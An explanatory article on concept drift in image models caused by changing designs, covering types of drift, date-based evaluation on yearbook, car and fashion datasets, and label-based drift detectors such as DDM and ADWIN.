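# Concept drift in vision models when designs change, and how retraining and fine-tuning correct it

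## What concept drift is and how changing designs cause it

Concept drift happens when the data a machine-learning model is used on changes over time, so that the patterns the model learned from older data fit the newer data less well. For vision models, which work with images, one common cause is that people redesign things. Buttons lose their borders, cars get slimmer headlights, and hemlines and haircuts change. A model trained on pictures of the old designs can then make more mistakes each year, even though the model has not changed.

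Schlimmer and Granger (1986), in *Beyond Incremental Processing*, described a learning program that had to cope with "concepts that change over time". They also described the difficulty, which persists today, of telling whether a wrong prediction comes from noise, meaning a stray error in the data, or from the start of a drift. Most models cannot respond in either case. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) notes that developers usually analyse a set of historical data once, so the resulting model reflects the world as it was at that moment.

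### How a vision model learns from labelled images

To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. An image classifier turns this grid into one label for the whole picture, such as "login screen" or "checkout page". The larger part of the model, the backbone, converts the pixels into an embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that summarises the visual content. A small last part, the classifier layer, uses the embedding to calculate a score for each possible label, and the model picks the label with the highest score. Developers can train the two parts separately. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) kept nine ready-made backbones unchanged and trained a new classifier layer on top of each.

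Training requires images that people have already labeled correctly. The training program compares the model's output with the right label and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives that label a lower probability. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, a probability of 0.9 for the right label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. The weights come to reflect whatever visual patterns happened to separate the labels in the training images, whether or not those patterns have anything to do with what a button is for.

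An object detector must also locate things, so it outputs a set of labelled boxes. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection*, built one to help expose dark patterns, which are interface designs that push users into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a small grey cancel button next to a large bright one that keeps the subscription running. They gathered 4,066 screenshots from 194 platforms and drew boxes by hand around buttons, checkboxes, input fields, pop-ups and QR codes. Their detector belongs to the YOLO ("you only look once") family. The original YOLO design divides the image into a grid and assigns each object to the cell that contains its centre. Each cell predicts class probabilities and several candidate boxes. Each box has a confidence score, which represents the probability that the box holds an object multiplied by its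 overlap with the true box. The loss adds up the errors in position, size, confidence and class. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned their detector, meaning that they took weights from earlier training on everyday objects and continued training on their screenshots.

The detector scored 92.8% mAP@50 on its validation images. This standard summary of detection quality accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Jang and colleagues overstate the result when they take it to mean that the detector succeeds more than nine times out of ten on live websites. The measure is not a hit rate (the detector found 88.1% of all elements, and 78.4% of buttons), and the validation screenshots come from the same collection as the training ones. The published collection is a snapshot dataset, which covers one period and has no later additions, so a good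 score on it is evidence about interfaces of that period.

The limit is statistical and applies to every test score. Developers want a low expected loss over all the images the model will process in use. They cannot compute this, so they average the loss over a sample, which gives a fair estimate only for the distribution the sample came from. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars using images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned to recognize the single texture the engine used for every roadside.

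Test scores can still help rank models when the data change. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a large comparison of models, reports that on several datasets accuracy on shifted data rises almost linearly with accuracy on familiar data, though there is a substantial gap between the two. A developer can therefore often use the old score to choose between two models, but should not expect the chosen model to perform at that level on new designs.

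### Three ways the data can change

Let X stand for an image and Y for its right label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of each combination of image and label, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) describes which images turn up and how often, and P(Y|X) describes which label is right for a given image. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 130 publications, uses this distinction to identify three sources of drift: P(X) changes alone, P(Y|X) changes alone, or both change together. The review finds that both change together in many real applications.

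Appearance drift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car detector trained only on images from sunny days. Rain and snow change the images, but not what counts as a car. Label-rule drift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same image now has a different correct label. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives "what passes for fashionable" as an example. The correct label for a photograph of a jacket changes when the jacket goes in or out of fashion.

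Label shift is defined by splitting the joint distribution the other way round, as P(Y) P(X|Y). The share of each class, P(Y), changes, while the appearance of each class, P(X|Y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained to recognise pneumonia from chest X-rays when 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January it flags 5%. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more patients have it. The true rate is probably above 5%, because a model trained on mostly healthy patients tends to predict "healthy" in doubtful cases.

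Label shift always comes with another change because, as Webb and colleagues point out, P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y|X) changes too. Suppose that one button in ten and one text label in ten look like the same grey rectangle. When buttons and text labels are equally common, such a rectangle is a button half the time. If buttons become three times as common as text labels, it is a button three-quarters of the time. P(Y|X) has changed even though the elements' designs and definitions have not. If every image has a single unambiguous label, label shift changes only P(X).

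| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance drift | P(X) | P(Y\|X) | covariate shift, virtual drift, data drift |
| Label-rule drift | P(Y\|X) | P(X), in the pure case | real drift, class drift, concept shift |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X\|Y) | prior probability shift, target shift |

The term "concept drift" has a broad and a strict sense. Lu and colleagues, Webb and colleagues, and Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, apply it to any change in P(X,Y). Holzinger and Colletti use it only for label-rule drift. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, tried to end the confusion by proposing "dataset shift" for any change in P(X,Y) and "concept shift" for label-rule drift. They had found published definitions of covariate shift that contradicted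 each other on whether P(Y|X) stays fixed. A decade later, the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) still notes that some researchers use "concept drift" only for real drift. In vision research, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Drift and Long-Tailed Distribution in Fine-Grained Visual Categorization*, assembled 11,195 photographs of succulent plants over 47 months and call the plants' seasonal colour changes concept drift. These changes are appearance drift, because the species, which is the label, stays the same.

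Some of the disagreement comes from whether X means the whole image or a single feature of it. Holzinger and Colletti cite old portraits as a field where concept drift in the strict sense is pronounced, and one of their datasets consists of American high-school portraits from 1905 to 2013, labeled by the sitter's sex. This is hard to accept if X is the whole photograph, since the right label for a portrait from 1950 is the same today. But it makes sense for a feature such as long hair. If long hair goes with one sex in one decade and with both in another, the probability of a label given long hair has changed. Similarly, an interface model that identifies buttons by a border and a shadow will make mistakes once designers put borders around text panels, even though each complete screenshot keeps its label. Barboza and colleagues describe a well-known related error, in which a classifier that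 relies on green pasture to recognize cows fails on a cow standing on a beach.

### How a change of design reaches the model

Most redesigns cause appearance drift, in which a known class gets a new look. Lu and colleagues observe that this kind of drift doesn't move the true decision boundary, the dividing line between classes. Accuracy still falls because training only approximates that boundary, and does so best where examples were plentiful. A model may have handled flat buttons poorly from the start, but they were too rare for anyone to notice until a redesign made them common.

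A change in the mix of designs brings such a weakness into the open. Take an invented detector that finds 95% of bordered buttons and 60% of flat ones, at a time when 90% of buttons have borders. Its recall, the share of real buttons that it finds, is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

Designers then turn to flat styles until only 30% of buttons have borders, and recall becomes

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%.

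The detector used to miss 85 of every 1,000 buttons and now misses 295, although the model and its success rate on each style have not changed. It would still find 91.5% of the buttons in its old test set, where nine-tenths are bordered. Recall falls by 3.5 percentage points for every ten-point shift from bordered to flat buttons, and stops falling at 60% when all the buttons are flat, provided the flat buttons themselves do not change further.

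A new class causes a different problem, because the classifier layer has outputs only for the labels in its training data. A detector trained before QR codes became common could only miss a QR code or mislabel it. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) treats the arrival of unknown classes as a special case of virtual drift because the labels of existing images do not change. That classification is defensible, but it understates the problem. For example, Lipton and colleagues' correction for label shift works only if the training data contain examples of every class.

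Old classes also become rarer. The supplement to *SHIFT15M* (2023), a dataset of outfits from a fashion network, shows that item counts change from year to year in some clothing categories and hardly at all in others. A class's decline does little direct harm to accuracy, but the model keeps predicting that class in doubtful cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with two overlapping classes that are equally common in training. If one class later makes up 80% of cases, the best dividing line moves towards the rarer class, but the model's line doesn't move. Vision models can have this problem from the day of release because, as Lipton and colleagues note, developers commonly train them on equal numbers of each class, and real frequencies are rarely equal.

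Concept drift can also occur without any action by designers, when a regulator, or a reviewer who checks labels for a company, decides that a design that used to be acceptable no longer is. The standard example comes from tax. Webb and colleagues note that when the law changes, so does the set of taxpayer attributes that go with the class "compliant". Definitions of deceptive design can change in the same way. Jang and colleagues mention the European Union's ban on dark patterns under the Digital Services Act and the Korea Fair Trade Commission's guidelines defining categories of dark patterns, and an authority that defines a category can redefine it. How exposed a model is to this kind of drift depends on what its labels mean. The five labels in Jang and colleagues' own dataset name components, and a new rule is unlikely to change what counts as a checkbox. The label "deceptive" is more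 exposed because it expresses a judgement that can be revised.

A classifier might sort screens into deceptive and acceptable and be right 90% of the time on every kind of screen. If a new rule reverses the label on 20% of screens, its accuracy drops from 90% to 74% on identical images. The 80% of screens with unchanged labels contribute 0.8 × 90% = 72 points of accuracy. On the reversed screens, the model is right only where it used to be wrong, which adds 0.2 × 10% = 2 points. A perfect model would drop further, from 100% to 80%, because it had learned the old rule more thoroughly.

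The 16-point drop assumes that the model was right on 90% of every kind of screen. New rules tend to concern borderline designs, on which a model is often unsure. If it had been right on only 60% of the affected screens, the reversal would lower its accuracy by 4 points instead. In either case the screenshots look the same as before, so inspecting them without labels could not reveal the change. A change of rule also makes some labels in the old training data wrong, whereas a move to flat buttons leaves them all correct and the dataset only lacks examples of the new design.

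### Sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring drift

Researchers also classify drift by how it unfolds over time. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between its starting point and end point. Sudden drift has a width of zero. An operating-system update that restyles every standard button overnight comes close to this, as does a rule on deceptive design that takes effect on a fixed date.

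In gradual drift, old and new designs exist side by side while the new one takes a growing share. This happens in car traffic, where each year's new models join a fleet of mostly older cars. It also happens within weeks when an app maker releases a redesign to a tenth of users, then half, then all. Each image shows either the old design or the new one, so the model's average loss changes with the proportion of each, as it did with the bordered and flat buttons.

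In incremental drift, the design passes through intermediate stages rather than switching from one design to another. For example, button corners get a little rounder with every release, or headlights get a little narrower with every model year. Any single step may cause no noticeable rise in errors. Incremental drift is not sharply distinct from gradual drift, and Khan and Sadaoui report that some researchers regard it as a variant of gradual drift. Real products often show both at once, for instance when users of five successive versions of an app are all active in the same month.

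Recurring drift brings back an earlier state. For example, *SHIFT15M* (2021) lists the change from summer to winter clothes among the shifts a fashion model has to handle, along with yearly changes in fashionable colours. Interface models face similar drift when shopping sites put on a holiday theme each December. Ye and colleagues distinguish periodic drift, which returns at regular intervals, from recurring drift, which may return at any time, as a revived fashion does.

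Webb and colleagues offer two measures that show what is unusual about recurring drift. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end. Its path length is the sum of all the movement in between. For street clothes from one July to the next, the magnitude may be close to zero and the path length large. Comparing the two Julys would show almost no drift, although a classifier trained only on July photographs would have had to classify months of coats and scarves.

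## How much accuracy a fixed model loses over the years

The most common way of testing a model does not reveal drift, because it mixes old and new images. Developers shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. If the dataset spans ten years, both parts contain images from every year, so nearly every design in the test set also occurs in the training set. After release, however, most of the images a model processes are newer than its training data. Developers can reproduce this situation by splitting the dataset by date, training on images up to a cutoff and testing on later ones.

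### Random splits and splits by date

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches on the American high-school portraits mentioned earlier, where the task is to tell whether the sitter is male or female and guessing would be right about 50% of the time. They trained a small convolutional network on portraits from 1930 to 1970. This kind of network learns local patterns by sliding filters over an image, so it can recognise them anywhere in the picture. The trained network was right on 98.0% of held-back portraits from the same years. On portraits from later decades, its accuracy averaged 79.5% and fell to 63.1% in the worst year.

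To check whether later portraits were harder to classify, Yao and colleagues trained another network on portraits from all years mixed together. It scored 94.6% on the same later portraits, against 82.0% for a network trained only on earlier portraits. Most of the loss therefore comes from the age of the training data. A developer who relied on a random split would have seen little sign of it.

The size of this gap is less certain than its direction. The 82.0% is labeled as the result of ordinary training, but it matches the result for a variant that trains on the years one after another. Using the 79.5% from ordinary training, the gap would be 15.1 points instead of 12.6. The description of the experiment also doesn't specify whether the mixed training set included some of the test portraits, which would inflate the 94.6%.

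The drop from 98.0% to 79.5% is also larger than is typical for the dataset, because Yao and colleagues tried a range of cutoffs and kept the one with the largest gap between past and future accuracy. On their satellite photographs, a network that classified land use lost much less accuracy, falling from 58.1% on images from 2002 to 2015 to 54.1% on images from 2016 and 2017. They also compared 13 training methods, several designed to resist changes in the data. The best raised accuracy on the later portraits to 84.3%, but none consistently beat ordinary training across all the datasets.

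### The temporal drift matrix

A single cutoff gives one result per model, and that result depends heavily on the date chosen. Holzinger and Colletti avoid the choice by using every possible cutoff. They divide the timeline into periods and train one model for each, on all the images up to and including that period. They then test every model on every period. The temporal drift matrix M collects the results:

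M_ij = accuracy of the model trained up to period i on images from period j

Each row belongs to one model and each column to one test period. The diagonal holds each model's accuracy on the last period it trained on, measured on images held back from training. Cells to the right of the diagonal show forward accuracy, and cells to the left show backward accuracy. An invented example with three periods looks like this:

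| Trained up to | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 90 | 82 | 74 |
| Period 2 | 88 | 91 | 84 |
| Period 3 | 85 | 89 | 92 |

Three numbers summarise the matrix. The in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, the future score is the average of all cells to the right of it, and the decay is the difference between them:

in-distribution score = (90 + 91 + 92) / 3 = 91

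future score = (82 + 74 + 84) / 3 = 80

decay = 91 − 80 = 11 points

The decay combines losses over short and long gaps. Grouping the cells by gap gives an average of 83 one period ahead and 74 two periods ahead, so the loss grows from 8 points to 17. Holzinger and Colletti plot such averages as a "forgetting curve", although the models have not forgotten anything and are being tested on images newer than their training data.

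Each column compares the models on the same test images. On the images of period 3, the three models score 74, 84 and 92. The 18-point gap between the oldest and newest models therefore cannot come from some periods being harder than others. It is the accuracy a developer gives up by keeping the oldest model, though part of it may come from the newest model's larger training set.

### A century of yearbook portraits

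Holzinger and Colletti filled in such a matrix for 37,921 yearbook portraits, with one period for each of 104 years between 1905 and 2013. They shrank each portrait to 32 by 32 pixels and repeated every training run five times. Twelve of their networks learned from the portraits alone. These came in four families, each in three sizes:

- Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) treat the image as a flat list of pixels and have no built-in notion of which pixels are neighbours.
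- Convolutional networks (CNNs) look for local patterns.
- Residual networks (ResNets) are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, which make deep networks easier to train.
- Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the image into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other.

The other nine models were the frozen backbones described earlier, each with a new classifier layer.

The table shows selected results. The in-distribution column is the sum of the published future score and the published decay. The last column is the decay divided by how far the model originally scored above the 50% expected from guessing.

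| Model | In-distribution (%) | Future (%) | Decay (points) | Share of lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, large | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| CNN, medium | 92.3 | 78.4 | 13.9 | 33% |
| ResNet, large | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| MLP, large | 84.9 | 72.7 | 12.2 | 35% |
| ConvNeXt-S, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP-B32, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| ViT-S16, frozen | 72.2 | 61.8 | 10.4 | 47% |
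| MLP, small | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3-S, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

The best convolutional networks lose about 14 points of accuracy, while the frozen backbones lose between 7.9 and 10.4. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that a network that is very good at finding distinguishing details relies on details specific to its own period, which are the first to stop being informative. They advise developers to consider how long a model must last before its next retraining, as well as its accuracy at release.

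However, these results give little reason to prefer the steadier models. The large CNN has the highest future score of all 21 models, and even the weakest CNN (74.7%) does better on future portraits than the best frozen backbone (70.6%). A model that starts near chance (50%) also has little accuracy to lose. DINOv3-S loses only 7.9 points, but that is half of its lead over chance, while the large CNN loses about a third of a much bigger lead. These results fit the pattern in *Accuracy on the Line*, where models that do better on familiar data usually also do better on shifted data.

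Over very long gaps, the accuracy of all the models converges to near 50%. But a gap of a hundred years is only possible for models whose training data ended by 1913, when portraits were scarce. On portraits from 1905, every model trained up to that year scores 40, 50, 60 or 70%, which suggests a test set of about ten pictures. These early models perform close to guessing from the start, so their accuracy at the longest gaps reflects tiny training sets as much as changing fashion.

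The losses also vary widely by cutoff year. For models trained up to 1944, the frozen backbones lose more than the CNNs (21.4 points on average against 16.7), which reverses the overall order. For models trained up to 1978, all five families do better on later portraits than on those from 1978 itself. The large CNN scores 85.9% on that year and 91.4% on the years that follow. The 1978 portraits were probably harder to classify, perhaps because many young men wore their hair long. Yao and colleagues also found that models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. A model's accuracy on designed things need not fall steadily over time if a later fashion resembles an earlier one.

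To see what the networks rely on, Holzinger and Colletti drew gradient saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would alter the output most. When they extended the training period from 1950 to 1970, the highlights of a large CNN shrank from scattered points over the cheeks and mouth to two bright spots at the eyes. The highlights of a large MLP covered the whole frame, including the background, in both cases. The maps support the claim that convolutional networks use finer details, but they do not establish that those details are the ones that went out of date, since a bright spot at the eyes could mean make-up, eyebrows, glasses or the shape of the face. Holzinger and Colletti call the analysis descriptive and say that it does not isolate the cues responsible.

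They also caution that they did not match the families for size. The smallest MLP, CNN and ResNet each lose less accuracy than the larger models in their family. The difference is clearest among the MLPs, where the smallest loses 7.1 points and the other two lose more than 12. Some of the apparent effect of architecture may therefore come from capacity. The portraits, at 32 by 32 pixels, may also put the frozen backbones at a disadvantage in the comparison, because these usually learn from much larger pictures.

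### Seventeen years of car photographs

Cars are a better test of design change than hair and clothes, which are designed only in a loose sense. Manufacturers redesign cars on known dates and keep the model name. For *CaMiT*, Lin, Ambaw and colleagues (2025) assembled 787,000 images of 190 car models, photographed between 2007 and 2023. Each image is labelled with the model name, such as Citroën C3, regardless of generation.

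Finding reliably dated images was the main difficulty. Lin and colleagues first tried the date filter of Google Images, but for the Renault Twingo they could not recover a publication date for half the results, and many of the others came from the wrong year. They then ran 425 queries on the photo site Flickr for each year from 2005 to 2023, which returned 7.5 million images. They used an object detector to crop out the cars, and a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to remove interiors, extreme close-ups and toys. After a check for overlapping cars, 5.87 million crops remained.

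Lin and colleagues used four models to label the cars. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-7B named each car, and GPT-4o confirmed or corrected the name. Two smaller classifiers, one trained on Qwen2.5-7B's answers and the other on GPT-4o's, also predicted the name. A crop was kept only if all four models agreed. People then checked 100 crops of each remaining car model and discarded 14 car models with frequent errors, which left about 99.6% of the labels correct. The test set has 30 crops for each car model and year, none from the same photograph as a training crop.

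The agreement rule also removes cars that the labelling models found hard to identify, which likely include recent redesigns. The dataset may therefore understate the drift.

In the static experiments, Lin and colleagues kept each backbone fixed and built a simple classifier for each year. They averaged the embeddings of each car model's training images from that year and assigned every test image to the car model with the nearest average. The 17 training years and 17 test years form a matrix of 289 combinations. Unlike in the yearbook matrix, each classifier learns from a single year rather than from all the years up to a cutoff, so it has not been trained on images from earlier years either.

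The table shows the results for the larger backbones. CLIP and DINOv2 are general-purpose models, and CLIP was trained on images paired with captions. MoCo v3 was trained only on unlabelled car photographs from 2005 to 2007. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, here on labelled cars from 2007.

| Backbone | Pretraining images | Same-year accuracy (%) | Backward accuracy (%) | Forward accuracy (%) | Forward loss (points) |
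|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 150 million | 32.6 | 26.1 | 25.3 | 7.3 |
| CLIP | 2 billion | 61.5 | 50.9 | 50.8 | 10.7 |
| CLIP with LoRA | 2 billion | 74.0 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 7.7 |
| MoCo v3 | 1.9 million | 73.0 | 59.7 | 63.9 | 9.1 |
| MoCo v3 with LoRA | 1.9 million | 76.5 | 63.2 | 67.4 | 9.1 |

In the car dataset, forward accuracy, measured on years after the training year, is 7 to 11 points below same-year accuracy. The average gap between training and test years is six years across all pairs in the dataset. In the yearbook matrix, the average gap is about 35 years, and the best networks lose about 14 points. Car recognition therefore loses several times more accuracy per year, although telling 190 car models apart is a finer task than sorting portraits into two groups, and accuracy on a two-way choice cannot fall far below 50%.

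Both the classifier and the backbone beneath it can go out of date. The diagonal of the matrix helps separate the two effects, because there the classifier is trained and tested on images from the same year. Lin and colleagues found that this same-year accuracy declined over the years with MoCo v3, while it was lower but steadier with the general-purpose backbones. They attribute the decline to the ageing of the MoCo backbone, which was last trained on photographs from 2007. The steadiness of the other backbones supports this explanation, since they were tested on the same images. However, the comparison is not a clean control, because CLIP's training images run up to 2021 and so overlap with most of the test years.

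### New car models, new designs and ageing cars

Lin and colleagues attribute most of the forward loss to car models that did not exist, or hardly appeared, in the training year. According to their appendix, the score for each test year covers all of that year's car models, including those absent from the training year. A classifier built from photographs of 2010 has no average for the Tesla Model S, which went on sale in 2012, so it gets all 30 test images of that car wrong in every later year, whether or not existing cars have been redesigned.

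Classes missing from the training data could explain much of the accuracy loss. If 12% of the car models in a test year were absent from the training year, and accuracy on the others stayed at 76.5%, overall accuracy would be 0.88 × 76.5% = 67.3%, which almost equals the forward accuracy of the adapted MoCo v3 backbone.

New car models seem to explain only part of the accuracy loss. The same classes are missing for every backbone, so they should reduce each one's accuracy by the same proportion. But CLIP with LoRA loses only about 10% of its same-year accuracy, while plain CLIP loses 17%. If no backbone recognises familiar cars better in later years than in the training year, missing classes can account for at most about 10%, or roughly 6 of the 10.7 points that plain CLIP loses. The remaining 4 or so would come from changes in the appearance of familiar car models. This bound is rough because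 the published averages combine easy and hard years. Measuring accuracy only on car models present in both years would show how much each cause contributes.

The appearance of car models clearly changes over time. Lin and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of each car model moved from year to year. The large movements generally coincide with popular new versions, such as the third-generation Citroën C3 in 2016 and the second-generation Volvo XC90 in 2015.

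Cars commonly stay on the road for more than ten years, however, so a photograph from 2020 may well show a C3 built in 2008. Photographs from 2008 and 2020 therefore differ for several reasons. Some of the later ones show a new generation, others show the same cars grown older, perhaps faded, dented or modified, and cameras have changed too. CaMiT's labels give the car model and the year of the photograph but not the car's generation, so they cannot separate the ageing of cars from the arrival of new designs.

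The Citroën 2CV and the Porsche 356 went out of production long before 2007, so only ageing, cameras and photographers' habits can change how they look in pictures. Both are among the car models whose embeddings moved least. New designs are therefore the more likely cause of the large movements, but this is only a partial check because collectors take unusually good care of old cars, which may limit the effects of ageing.

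Old cars also slow the drift, because they keep familiar designs in the pictures for years. Once a software update has replaced the old version for everyone, the old design stops appearing in new screenshots, so interface models could lose accuracy faster than the car results suggest.

### Fashion outfits over four years

The earlier fashion dataset *SHIFT15M* gives a shorter series on a different task. It contains 2.6 million outfits that users of a Japanese fashion site put together between 2010 and 2020. A model is given half of an outfit and must pick the other half from several candidates. With four candidates, accuracy fell every year, from 92.4% for outfits from 2013, apparently the year of the model's training data, to 85.5% for outfits from 2017. With eight candidates, it also fell every year, from 84.5% to 74.1%.

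Giving more weight to training outfits that resembled the later ones helped only slightly. The better of two weighting schemes recovered about one point of the loss for 2017.

*SHIFT15M* treats this as appearance drift, but label-rule drift probably contributes too, because users' ideas of what goes together change. The measurements cannot separate the two effects. For legal reasons, the dataset contains embeddings from an older image network instead of the photographs, so it cannot be used to test whether a newer backbone would extract more information from photographs of the same clothes.

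### Whether broad pretraining removes the loss

Results for frozen backbones suggest that training on billions of varied images does not automatically protect a model from drift, even though those images include far more designs than any car or fashion dataset. CLIP's developers collected its training images years after the last yearbook portrait was taken, so the backbone had access to newer styles than any in the test. Its accuracy still fell by 9.1 points on future portraits, because the classifier layer on top was trained only on older ones. In the car experiments, plain CLIP had the largest forward loss in the table, even though its training images overlap with most of the test years and may have raised its scores on recent cars.

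Both studies used backbones that are old by late 2026, CLIP from 2021 and DINOv2 from 2023, with a very simple classifier. Current vision-language models can name what they see without any classifier trained on dated examples. The labelling of CaMiT gives a hint of what this makes possible. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o both named a car in 1.36 million crops, and they gave exactly the same brand and model for 963,000 of them, although GPT-4o saw Qwen's answer first. But the photographs end in 2023, so they cannot show how such models handle later designs.

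Searches of research papers found no 2026 test of a current vision-language model on recent designs sorted by date. The closest work covers other subjects. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested whether two versions of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, could judge from a Reddit post's image and title whether the post was true or fake. The posts dated from 2012 to 2019, well before the model's training cutoff of August 2024, yet older test results still predicted later performance less well than recent ones did. But accuracy rose over the years, so an out-of-date test score can also be too low.

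*A Matter of Time* (2025) tested how well 37 vision-language models could date what an image shows. The results depended strongly on the model, its training data and the wording of the prompt. The better models evidently contain information about the period of a design, but dating tests do not measure whether they also label new designs correctly.

Two other benchmarks point to weaknesses but don't measure how much accuracy models lose each year on designed objects. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) cites recent findings that large multimodal models, which combine images with language, remain unreliable at distinguishing closely related categories. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), which is about updating what such models know, starts from the premise that they have outdated information and gaps in their knowledge after their training cutoff.

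A test of current models would have to score naming a new design separately from recognising what kind of object it is. A vision-language model will probably recognise a car launched after its training cutoff as a car, and a redesigned button as a button. It can give the new car's name only if the badge is legible, or if the user or a web search supplies the missing information.

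## Detecting drift after deployment

The losses described so far were measured on datasets in which every image has a date and a correct label. Operators of a deployed model know when each image arrived but rarely know its correct label. If they have labels for some recent images, they can count the model's errors on them. Otherwise, they can only compare recent images or model outputs with older ones.

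A drift detector is a program that repeats such a comparison and raises an alarm when a measured value crosses a threshold. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) describes how to score detectors on test data where the start of the drift is known. The first alarm within a fixed number of items after that point counts as a true detection, and the delay is the number of items between that point and the alarm. Later alarms in the same period are repeats, and alarms at any other time are false. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) defines a perfect detector as one with no delay and no false alarms, which real detectors can only approach.

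### Counting errors

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Fellicious, Julka and colleagues (2024), in *DriftGAN*, count among the earliest detectors based on labels, stores only a few numbers. After each labelled image it updates the error rate so far, p, and the standard deviation of that rate, σ = √(p(1 − p)/t), where t is the number of labelled images. It also keeps p_min and σ_min, the values from the moment when p + σ was lowest. DDM gives a warning when

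p + σ ≥ p_min + 2σ_min

and declares a drift when

p + σ ≥ p_min + 3σ_min.

Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of its first 1,000 labelled images. Then σ is 0.95 percentage points, and the drift threshold is about 12.8%. If a redesign doubles the error rate to 20%, DDM gives a warning after about 105 more images and declares a drift after about 240. If the model had already processed 10,000 images before the redesign, DDM would take about 640 to declare a drift, because the older results would keep the overall error rate low. RDDM, a later version, reduces this delay by discarding outdated results.

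ADWIN (adaptive windowing) stores the recent results themselves, as a list with a one for each error and a zero for each correct answer. After new labels arrive, it splits the list into an older and a newer part at many different points and compares the two error rates. It raises an alarm if the difference at any split exceeds

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m), where 1/m = 1/n_old + 1/n_new.

The lengths of the whole list and its older and newer parts are n, n_old and n_new, and δ sets the detector's sensitivity (0.002 is a common default). After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part, so the list shrinks after a drift and grows while nothing changes. With 1,000 results in each part, the error rates must differ by 12.3 percentage points to trigger an alarm. With 10,000 in each part, 4.2 points are enough. Software versions often use a tighter threshold that accounts for the variance of the errors.

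Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, compared several detectors on synthetic streams of 20,000 non-image items. In some streams the rule changed halfway through, in some only the inputs changed, and in others nothing changed, with ten runs of each kind. D3, the last detector in the table, uses no labels.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed drifts | Delay when it detected a drift (items) |
|---|---|---|---|
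| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one type of rule change | 56 to 5,320 |
| D3 | 0% | every rule change | 1,000 |

DDM had some of the shortest delays, but it raised false alarms on unchanging data at every setting Oda tried. Page-Hinkley, which adds up the amount by which errors exceed their average, avoided false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift of the type that ADWIN mostly missed. These rates may not apply to a deployed vision model, because the monitored model in Oda's test kept learning during the stream, which alone could change its error rate.

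The error rate also changes with the mix of classes. Suppose a model is right on 90% of deceptive screens and 70% of acceptable ones. If half of all screens are deceptive, its error rate is 20%. If only 10% are deceptive, the error rate rises to 28%, although the model handles each class as well as before. With a classifier of this kind, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that DDM's false-alarm rate rose as much as 70 points above the expected level. Such an alarm is correct as a sign that the model is making more mistakes, but false as a sign of label-rule drift. Recording the error rate separately for each class avoids this confusion.

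A model's error rate stays the same when its probabilities change but its answers don't. To detect such changes, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, monitor an index equal to one minus the probability that the model gave to the right label. If that probability drops from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer is still correct, but the index rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Their detector sorts the index values into bins and uses a chi-square test to compare an older stretch of data with a newer one. They prove that two stretches with the same distribution across the bins also have the same error rate, and conclude that the index is at least as sensitive as the error rate. The proof doesn't fully support this conclusion, because when labels are few, a test that spreads them over many bins can miss a rise in errors that a direct comparison of error rates would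 catch.

### The cost of late labels

All these methods have to wait for labels. Oda measured the effect of this delay with his own detector, which uses both inputs and labels. It detected a change of rule after 1,300 items when the labels came at once, after 2,300 when they came 1,000 items late, and after 3,300 when they came 2,000 items late. The label delay adds directly to the detector's own delay. A team that labels its screenshots two weeks after collecting them therefore needs at least two weeks to discover a rise in errors.

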